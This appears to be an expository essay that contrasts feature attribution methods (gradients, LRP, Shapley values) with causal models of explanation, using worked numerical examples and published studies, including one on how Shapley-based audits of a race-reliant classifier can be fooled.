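# Causal approaches to explaining machine-learning models, and how they differ from feature attribution

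## Feature attributions and causal models: the basic ideas

A trained machine-learning model is a function f, fitted to data by a computer, that takes a list of d inputs, the features x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns an output f(x). For example, a model might take the facts on a loan application and return a credit score, or take the pixels of a photograph and return a label such as "horse". Engineers can write f down exactly, but in a large neural network it may contain billions of fitted numbers, and people can't tell from reading them why a particular application got its score. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to answer such questions.

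The most familiar tool for explaining machine-learning models is feature attribution, a family of methods that give each feature a number for its share in one prediction. Critics object that these numbers reflect correlations, and argue that an explanation needs causal concepts, above all the idea of what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone.

*From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives a small example that can be used to try out both kinds of explanation. Two genes, A and B, correlate equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Gene A helps produce the trait, while gene B has no effect on it and only shares a common cause with it. The correlations alone do not distinguish the genes, but knocking out A would reduce the trait and knocking out B would not change it.

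Suppose the trait is a plant's height in centimetres, and the activity of each gene averages 10 units. A model trained on many such plants has learned f(a, b) = a + b. For a plant with both genes at 12, it predicts 24 cm, and the task is to explain why.

### Scores for features

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a list of signed numbers, one per feature. Most methods are designed to produce numbers that add up to f(x) − f(x′). The baseline x′ is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or an average plant.

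The cheapest methods use the gradient. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes a little and the other features stay put. Researchers who work with images compute it for every pixel and draw the result as a heatmap over the picture. A feature attribution in that form is a saliency map. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value:

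φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the plant model both derivatives equal 1, so each gene gets a score of 12, and the two scores add up to the predicted 24. The method splits the prediction exactly for a linear model like this one, but it can be less accurate for curved functions. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where the curve has flattened and its slope is only 0.034. The method therefore gives x a score close to zero, even though x accounts for the whole output.

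Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes through the inside of a network instead. A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a result. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to run back through the layers with a quantity they call relevance. It starts as the output f(x). Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, until all of it lies on the input features, and the total has to stay the same at every layer:

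f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (inputs)

This conservation rule does not fix who gets what, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. One could divide f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The total would be right, but every pixel would then carry the same sign as the prediction, as though nothing in a picture could ever count against "cat". So they also suggest a way of dividing. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and feeds neuron k through a connection of weight wᵢₖ, it gets back from k the share

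Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Suppose neuron k has relevance 6 and received the signals 4 and −1, which sum to 3. Its two inputs then receive 6 · 4/3 = 8 and 6 · (−1)/3 = −2, which sum to 6. The second input's score is negative because its signal opposed the total. In the plant model, which has a single layer, each gene gets 24 · 12/24 = 12, the same as before. This agreement is expected. One common version of LRP adds a tiny constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and Sarpong and Commey note that this version reduces to gradient times input in a broad class of networks, those that have no constant terms and whose units pass positive signals and block negative ones. Other versions divide the relevance differently and give other heatmaps.

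Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. For attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S count as known. The missing features still need some value before f can run, and researchers disagree about how to choose it; the simplest way is to copy it from a fixed baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is then

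φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before i when all d features line up in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can arrive. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

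φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

For the plant, the baseline is the average plant (10, 10). Then v(∅) = 20, v({A}) = 22, v({B}) = 22 and v({A, B}) = 24. Each gene adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so each has an attribution of 2, and the two attributions sum to the 4 cm by which the prediction exceeds the average.

The averaging only matters when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the first feature changed to 1 adds nothing and the second adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 already has its final value and gets 0, while feature 2 gets the full 1. Both splits are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

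Shapley proved that his formula is the only one to meet four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and a player's share in a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in each game. Calculating the shares exactly requires v for all 2^d sets of features, which becomes infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software usually samples or exploits the structure of the model.

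Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps for image networks in 2013, Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular, in 2017. All three are still in everyday use. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution "one of the dominant interfaces" between complex models and the people who use them. *Causal SHAP* (2025) proposes a Shapley method that takes account of causes and compares it with five other Shapley-based methods. LRP is also used in epidemiology, as part of a causal method called Causes of Outcome Learning.

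A case that LRP's developers like to tell shows what people get out of a heatmap. *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, to which two of the developers belong, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer found the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the label changed to "horse". Changing the images in this way is an experiment, which is the starting point of the causal tradition.

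Attribution scores are less reliable than such successes suggest, because two methods often disagree about the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between the methods' explanations was below 0.5.

### Equations for causes

The function f(a, b) = a + b contains no information about how the plants came to be the height they are. A structural causal model does. It is a set of equations, one per variable, that state how each variable arises from its direct causes and from noise. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write each equation as

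Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, its "parents", and Uᵢ for everything the model leaves unexplained. The sign := marks an assignment that runs one way. Ordinary algebra would let a reader solve the equation for the cause, but the result would no longer describe how anything comes about.

For the plants, let Z be a regulator that drives both gene B and growth, and let Y be the height:

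Z := U_Z
A := 10 + U_A
B := 10 + Z + U_B
Y := 10 + A + 2Z + U_Y

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. U_B and U_Z have equal variance, and U_A has twice as much, so the two genes vary equally and have the same correlation with height. Gene B does not appear in the equation for Y.

A causal graph shows the same structure without the arithmetic, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Here the arrows are A → Y, Z → B and Z → Y. The regulator Z is a confounder (a common cause) of B and Y, which makes them correlate although neither affects the other.

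These equations also explain why training produced the formula a + b. When B is above 10, Z accounts for half of the excess on average, and each unit of Z adds 2 cm to height. So each extra unit of B goes with one extra centimetre, as each extra unit of A does. The formula a + b is therefore the best possible prediction of height from the two genes, and the training worked correctly.

An intervention, written do(B = b), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, one strikes out the line for B and writes B := b in its place. In the graph, one deletes every arrow that points into B. The other equations stay as they are. This gives a precise sense to the difference between seeing a value and setting it:

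E[Y | B = b] = Σ_z p(z | b) · E[Y | z, b]
E[Y | do(B = b)] = Σ_z p(z) · E[Y | z, b]

(For a continuous regulator, the sums become integrals.) The two lines differ only in the weights on Z. Low gene B activity in an observed plant is evidence that the regulator is low as well, so the weights are p(z | b). If someone knocks the gene out, its inactivity is no longer evidence about the regulator, so the weights are p(z). Plants that happen to have B = 0 would average 10 cm, but plants in which a biologist has forced B to 0 would average 20 cm, the same as untreated plants. For gene A, both expectations are 10 cm, because A is linked to height only through its own effect.

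*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler example, the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading predicts the pressure in the boiler well, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, the reverse of a confounder. Height is a collider of A and Z, since both arrows run into it. Conditioning on a collider can create a correlation between variables that are otherwise independent. Across all plants, genes A and B are independent. Among plants of one particular height, a plant with high A tends to have a smaller contribution from the regulator, Z, so its B tends to be low. If U_Y is negligible, the correlation between the genes within such a group is −0.5. A biologist who sampled only plants of that height might wrongly conclude that one gene suppresses the other.

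### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with this theory, sorts questions into three levels that he calls the ladder of causation. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) illustrates them with a heated apartment. How likely is the apartment to be warm if I see that the heating is on? Will it get warm if I turn the heating on? How comfortable would it have been if I had kept the heating off? The last is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in this same case if some variable had been different.

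To answer a counterfactual question, we use what actually happened to work out the noise, then change the relevant equation and recalculate. Suppose a plant with both genes at 12 grew to 25 cm. By the equation for height, 25 = 10 + 12 + (2Z + U_Y), so the plant's background terms add up to 3. Setting A to 0 and keeping the 3 gives a height of 13 cm. The average for plants without gene A is 10 cm. This plant would have grown taller than average because its background was favourable, which we can infer only from its actual height.

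| Level | Question | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How tall, on average, are plants in which the gene happens to be at 0? | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Intervention | How tall, on average, would plants be if a biologist knocked the gene out? | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Counterfactual | How tall would this 25 cm plant have been without the gene's activity? | 13 cm | 25 cm |

The genes look alike only in the top row, and that is the row a model trained on observations learns from.

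The lower rows require more knowledge and stronger assumptions. Nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, since the plant grew only once, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some researchers regard such statements as unscientific for that reason. Computing a counterfactual also requires the equations themselves, whereas a causal graph and the observed probabilities are enough for many interventions. Observed data may not be enough to determine even the graph. If two variables are correlated, the data fit equally well whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a third causes both. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and we identify wealth as the likely confounder by common sense, not from the figures. The independence of the noise terms is also an assumption, which rules out common causes missing from the model. A biologist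 who had never heard of the regulator Z could not discover it from measurements of B and height alone, though a knock-out experiment would at least show that B has no effect on height.

In explainable AI, a "counterfactual explanation" usually means the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's prediction, as in "you would have received the loan with $10,000 more income". Carloni and colleagues stress that this is quite distinct from a counterfactual in the causal sense. Finding a counterfactual explanation requires only the model f, without any account of what determines the applicant's income or other characteristics.

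### The complaint against attributions

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, classes feature importances and saliency maps as "correlation-based explanations". Karimi grants that they may be good enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, but argues that people who want to intervene or who face high-stakes decisions need at least an approximate causal model. Carloni and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on causality and explainable AI and found that lack of causality was a recurring criticism. The argument is that models learn correlations from their training data, so nobody should draw causal conclusions from their parameters or predictions, and explanations of the models have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey, who are not hostile to attribution, say that most methods compute "associational quantities" and that the scores become causal only under assumptions about the data that authors rarely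 state.

Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the complaint with a lender that cares mainly about an applicant's yearly income, which correlates with education, industry and type of job. A non-causal attribution method may give all of these features high scores. A rejected applicant might then plan a change of career, when asking for a promotion would have been quicker. But the features other than income won't always get high scores. If the lender's model uses only income, the gradient for every other feature is exactly zero, and whether those features get any credit from Shapley values depends on how the method fills in missing features.

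The plant example seems to support the critics better. Every method above gave the two genes equal scores, but a breeder who relied on those scores could spend a season knocking out gene B and harvest plants of the same height as before. The equal scores are wrong as a description of the plant, but it is much less clear that they are wrong as a description of the model, which does add one centimetre to its prediction for each unit of b. Anyone can confirm this by changing b and running f again.

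## Explaining the model and explaining the world

Someone who asks why a lender's model gave an applicant a low score may want to know which inputs to f moved the output, and by how much. Or they may want to know what makes applicants like this one fail to repay, which is a question about people rather than the model. In the plant example, the equal scores for genes A and B correctly explain the model's output but are wrong as an explanation of the plant.

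The inputs of a program always cause its output. If someone edits one number on the application form, runs f again and gets a different score, the edit caused the difference, since nothing else changed. But the inputs need not cause the thing the program predicts. A program that detects flu might take body temperature as an input, and a higher temperature will then raise its estimate of the chance of flu. In the patient, however, the flu causes the fever, so a pill that brings down the fever does not cure the flu.

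Grégoire Montavon, who helped develop LRP, bases his lecture *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI* (2025) on this difference, separating auditing from understanding. An auditor uses the explanation method to inspect the model. A scientist who wants to understand a natural system or process, such as the biology of a tumour, uses both the model and the explanation method as tools. A true account of f is enough for an audit, however poor f is, but understanding also requires an inference from f to the world.

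Montavon is fairly optimistic about that step. The lecture contrasts older, simpler models, which relied on weak correlates, with recent deep networks, which show signs of an "increased focus on causal features". In one project, Montavon's group applied LRP to a network trained on protein data and ranked 10,731 possible interactions by strength. Of the top 100, 56 were already in Reactome, a database of biological pathways, against 42 for GENIE3, a leading rival method. The scores are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but they don't show what would happen if someone altered one of the proteins.

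### What "correlational" can mean

Critics who call attributions correlational may be making any of three claims, and the claims are not true of the same things.

Sometimes the complaint is about the model. Training adjusts f to predict well, and anything that correlates with the target can improve its predictions. This is true of nearly every model fitted to observed data, however we explain it. Even a flawless experiment on f, in which we change b and rerun the program, only measures the association that the model has learned between gene B and height.

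Under some conditions, though, such an experiment does reveal causes in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider the average change in the output, over the data, when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. They prove that this average is non-zero for the direct causes of the target and no other features if four conditions hold: the independences in the data match those in the causal graph, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, no variable is missing, and no feature is an effect of the target. The flu program violates the fourth condition, and the plant model violates the third because nobody measured the regulator Z. If Z were an input, the best prediction would be 10 + a + 2z, which gives gene B no weight.

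Cheng and colleagues also allow for some missing causes. If a missing cause has a measured effect, they accept that effect as a "proxy" and count a non-zero score for the proxy as a success. This may be good enough for judging whether a model has picked up the right part of the mechanism, but it doesn't help the breeder, because gene B is such a proxy for Z.

The complaint can also be that readers may take a score as advice on what to change in the world. SHAP's own documentation warns against this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, where Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues call it "tempting" to assume that the tool identifies what decision makers should manipulate.

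The most careful evidence that people take explanations of a model as explanations of the world comes from research on counterfactual explanations. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people how a friend, Tom, could raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The people who read explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on these factors. But their ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were no higher than those of people who saw only the prediction, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was fairly small,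 but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a note saying that AI systems learn correlations reduced the recommendations to the level of the group without explanations.

The words "if Tom had owned" suggest causation more openly than a bar chart of scores does, and there is less evidence that people read feature attributions causally. *EUCA* (2021), a user study of several kinds of explanation, found that some participants assumed attributions were causal, and that people were likely to act on the features with the highest scores. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a jobseeker whose age group, "56+", raises an algorithm's estimate of the risk of long-term unemployment. A counsellor is likely to conclude that being 56 or older causes long-term unemployment, which the score does not establish. In *The Duet of Representations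 and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), Wan, Belo and colleagues ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. The drop in decision quality is the reported finding, and Wan and colleagues offer "causal overattribution" as their explanation for it.

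People can also misread a feature's score as showing how the model's prediction would respond to a change in that feature. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to infer which way to change it. This inference fails even in a linear model. In f = a + b, gene A at 8 units gets −2 because it is below its average of 10, and raising it increases the prediction. In f = a − b, gene B at 12 units also gets −2 because it is above its average of 10, but raising it lowers the prediction.

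Finally, the complaint can be that the scoring rule itself mixes in correlations between features. This is true of conditional Shapley values, which draw the missing features from the data based on how they relate to the known ones. Marginal Shapley values also draw the missing features from the data, but independently of the known ones. The complaint is false of gradients, LRP and Shapley values with a fixed baseline, which use only f, the input and sometimes a baseline.

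### A feature that cancels noise

Imagine two microphones. One stands in front of a speaker and picks up the voice plus the hum of an air conditioner. The other hangs beside the air conditioner and picks up only the hum. Write S for the voice and N for the hum, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of each other:

x₁ = S + N
x₂ = N
target = S

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the voice exactly. With only the first microphone, the best guess would be x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The second microphone alone doesn't help predict the voice, because the hum is unrelated to it. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, which is a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

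Suppose the readings are (3, 2), so that f = 1. For marginal Shapley values, a missing microphone simply gets its average, 0. Then v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = −2 and v({1, 2}) = 1, and the formula for two features gives

φ₁ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−2)) = 3
φ₂ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −2

For conditional Shapley values, we fill in the missing reading with what the other one would lead us to expect. Half of the variance of x₁ comes from the hum, so a reading of x₁ = 3 suggests a hum of 1.5, and v({1}) = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A reading of x₂ = 2 fixes the hum at 2 and leaves the expected voice at 0, so we expect x₁ = 2, and v({2}) = 2 − 2 = 0. Now

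φ₁ = ½ (1.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1.25
φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = −0.25

When x₂ comes first, it adds nothing because it carries no information about the voice. When it comes second, it shows that the hum was 2 rather than the expected 1.5, which lowers the estimate of the voice by half a unit. The score is much smaller than before, but not zero.

| Scoring rule | x₁ | x₂ | Uses correlations between features? |
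|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | No |
| Gradient times input, LRP, marginal Shapley | 3 | −2 | No |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.25 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 | Yes |

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out such scores algebraically for more than a dozen methods. Their problem has the same form, except that the target takes only two values and the correlation between the noise in the two features can vary. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise was correlated. These included both kinds of Shapley value, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and counterfactual explanations. In the microphone example, the nearest input at which f falls to zero is (2.5, 2.5), so a counterfactual explanation would involve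 increasing the hum reading. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all used the statistics of the data. The simplest, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern, is the covariance in the last row of the table.

Using correlations can also mislead. A cruder model, f = x₁, does not use the second microphone. At (3, 2), its marginal Shapley values are 3 and 0, but its conditional ones are 2 and 1. The second microphone gets credit because its reading helps predict x₁. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or the data.

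### Can attributions validate a model?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use suppressor variables to criticize feature attribution broadly. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change to get a better outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that all three uses depend on what they call the statistical association property: if a method marks a feature as important, then that feature is statistically associated with the target. Most popular methods lack this property, as the second microphone example shows. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably serve any of the three purposes.

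Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for age, and knows age is unrelated to the disease, may reject a good model. Something similar can happen with a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using a link between sex and past evaluations, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. An auditor would want to respond to these cases in opposite ways, but can't distinguish them from the score alone.

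The same group (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) had already tested the point on artificial images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 8×8-pixel images at several levels of noise. The signal that separated the two classes lay in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, lay in the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers learned the task almost perfectly when the signal was strong. The researchers then measured how well each explanation method ranked the pixels with signal above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the pattern method and its relatives came close to 1. LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distracting pattern, than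 to the lower left corner, which held only signal.

Defenders of attribution can answer that these scores are correct, because the second microphone does affect the model's output. Changing x₂ from 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who deleted x₂ as irrelevant would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and one who wants to know what happens when the second microphone breaks needs to know that the model depends on it. On this view, the test with artificial images may count accurate attributions as errors, since the classifiers did use the pixels on the right. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish the features that influence a model from those related to its target, and Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features influence the model.

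Haufe and colleagues, however, question whether a model like this "uses" x₂ at all. Its output equals the voice and is independent of the hum. Turning up the air conditioner raises both readings by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged, but editing only the value of x₂ changes the output. These results are compatible because the first intervention changes the hum in the room, while the second changes an input to the program.

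I think the reply succeeds for questions about f, but it gives up the kind of validation that Haufe and colleagues are attacking.

A doctor or loan officer who checks a model against expert knowledge compares its scores with what is known about the world, but the same scores can arise from very different causal relationships. Let x₁ be a household's income and x₂ its spending, both measured from the average, and let the target be its savings. The best model is again f = x₁ − x₂, with marginal Shapley values of 3 and −2 at (3, 2). Here spending reduces savings, whereas in the earlier example the hum has no effect on the voice. We need to know how the data were generated to tell the two cases apart.

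The statistical association property would not satisfy a causal critic either. Gene B correlates with height, so a method with the property may still give it a high score. Such a method would not mislead the doctor about age, but it could still lead the breeder to waste a season on gene B. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

### The horse and the watermark

The horse-classifier study is an audit in Montavon's sense because the researchers wanted to know what the model did, not to learn about horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, with a deep neural network trained on the same 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate on horses. But for some horse pictures, the older model's LRP heatmap was concentrated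 on a source tag in the lower left corner, while the network's highlighted the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag undermined the older model's "horse" prediction but left the network's almost unchanged.

The tag correlated with the label "horse" in that collection, so it is not a suppressor, and even a method with the statistical association property could highlight it. But the tag had no effect on whether people called the animals horses, and a model that relies on it will fail on photographs without tags. The audit only had to show that the model relied on the tag, and the cut-and-paste experiment showed this directly.

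In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much the heatmap contributed, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained one group of networks on data with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second group on data with the watermark on half of each, and a third on data without watermarks. The first group learned to rely on the watermark, and its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs.

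The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

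Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it more importance than networks trained on uninformative watermarks did. We would expect the reverse if the trained networks used the watermarks in order to subtract them, as with the second microphone. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture. They also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The networks performed about as well as before, but two of the methods, including one version of LRP, now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The formula for gradient times input shows how this can happen, because it multiplies by the pixel's own number, so a pixel coded as 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the model does with it.

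This is a more serious problem for attribution than the suppressor cases, because it casts doubt on the scores even as descriptions of the model. It does not fully fit the horse study, where LRP highlighted the tag for one model and the horse and rider for the other. If only the picture mattered, the two heatmaps should have looked alike. But that study compared two very different kinds of model, while Clark and colleagues varied the training data and kept the type of network the same, so theirs is the better controlled test. The heatmap led Lapuschkin and colleagues to look at a corner of the pictures that nobody had noticed, but their evidence that the model relied on the tag came from removing it and pasting it elsewhere.

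## Observing a feature's value and setting it

A Shapley value depends on v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known, so it also depends on what replaces the missing features. Sarpong and Commey call the definition of v "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution, and much of the debate over whether Shapley values are causal is about this choice.

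Instead of using a fixed baseline, the two rules that researchers argue about take the missing values from the data. Write x_S for the known values and X_M for the missing features, which vary at random:

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_M) | X_S = x_S ]
Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_M) ]

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference with a small table, one row per case. For the conditional rule, we keep only the rows in which the known features have the values x_S, and average f over them. For the marginal rule, we keep every row, overwrite the known columns with x_S, and average f over the altered rows. The two averages are equal if the features are independent, but otherwise generally differ.

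SHAP originally mixed the two. Lundberg and Lee defined v by the conditional rule in 2017, but conditional averages are hard to estimate, so they approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum objected that this made SHAP worse, because v should have been defined by marginal averages from the start.

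### The program's inputs and the object's features

A patient has a temperature, and a diagnostic program has an input field labelled "temperature". The two numbers are usually equal because a nurse copies one into the other, but someone could type in a different number. Janzing and colleagues therefore treat them as separate variables, the true feature X̃ᵢ and the input Xᵢ. In their causal graph, an arrow runs from each true feature to its input, and from each input to Y, which is the program's output, not the patient's actual illness. The true features may cause one another or share causes in any way, but no arrows run between the inputs.

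Now suppose we set the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts the arrows that run into those inputs from the true features. The remaining inputs still copy their own true features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The expected output is therefore

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_M) ]

which is the marginal rule. The only causal fact in this derivation is that the inputs cause the output. Nobody has to know how fever, age and blood pressure affect one another in the patient.

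The conditional rule corresponds to observing the inputs without changing them. A high reading in one field is then evidence about the patient, and therefore about the other fields, so the average combines the effect of that input with the effects of everything correlated with it.

Janzing and colleagues show the consequences with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and two binary features that are always equal, each being 1 with probability ½. For example, a clinic might have stored the same yes-or-no answer in two columns and use a program that reads only the first. For a patient with (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the method divides the difference of ½ between the two columns.

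| Known features | v(S), conditional | v(S), marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 tells us that x₁ = 1 as well. Under the marginal rule, x₁ keeps its average. The conditional Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼
φ₂ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

and the marginal ones are

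φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − ½) = ½
φ₂ = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

So the conditional rule gives half of the credit to x₂, a column that the program never uses. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who never adds anything gets zero, because the condition applies to v, and under the conditional rule x₂ adds something to v when it arrives first. The theorem does not prevent credit from going to a feature that f does not use, and Janzing and colleagues assume, reasonably, that most users care about f.

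They also ran experiments with linear models, taking the true contribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), its coefficient times its distance from the average. In one set, they simulated three or ten Gaussian features and gave some of them a coefficient of zero. In another, they used 10,299 recordings from smartphone motion sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal values were closer to the true contributions than the conditional values were.

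This result was guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature j is exactly αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), so the experiments compared both rules with the marginal rule, and only sampling error could keep the marginal values from a perfect score. What the tests do show is that the conditional values differ noticeably in practice. Rozenfeld gives the size of the difference for two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

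φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores feature 1 (β₁ = 0), the feature still receives an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2. The marginal rule must be justified by the argument about inputs, which I find convincing as long as the question is about the program.

### Combinations that never occur

Filling in the marginal column of the table requires running the program on (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the clinic has no such patients. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model whose inputs include age and possession of a driving licence. The marginal rule will eventually run this model on a licensed driver below the legal age. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates the problem using images of handwritten digits that combine pixels from two pictures. Realistic inputs lie in a region that researchers call the data manifold, and training does little to determine what f returns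 outside it.

Two models can therefore give the same outputs on all real data and still have very different marginal scores. In the clinic, the formula 11x₁ − 10x₂ equals x₁ for every actual patient. At (1, 1), however, its marginal Shapley values are 5.5 and −5, compared with ½ and 0 for the simpler formula. The conditional values are ¼ and ¼ for both formulas.

A dishonest developer can exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature such as race. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who took models that relied solely on such a feature and changed their behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the Shapley values gave the feature no credit. Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2019 argument for the marginal rule, tried a version of the attack on records of 6,172 defendants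 from Broward County, Florida. Their classifier used only race when an input looked real and only two invented columns when it did not. Across 500 defendants, both the marginal and the conditional values ranked an invented column first more often than they ranked race first. The conditional values did so here because Taufiq and colleagues had made the invented columns correlate with race.

The marginal scores are arguably still accurate. The program 11x₁ − 10x₂ depends strongly on both columns, and an engineer would want to know this before a typing error makes the columns differ. Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, sees the difficulty as a practical one caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and thinks it can often be partly remedied. I don't think this covers the deliberate attack, because more data about real defendants would not constrain what the classifier does with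 unreal ones. An auditor mainly wants to know how it treats the real ones.

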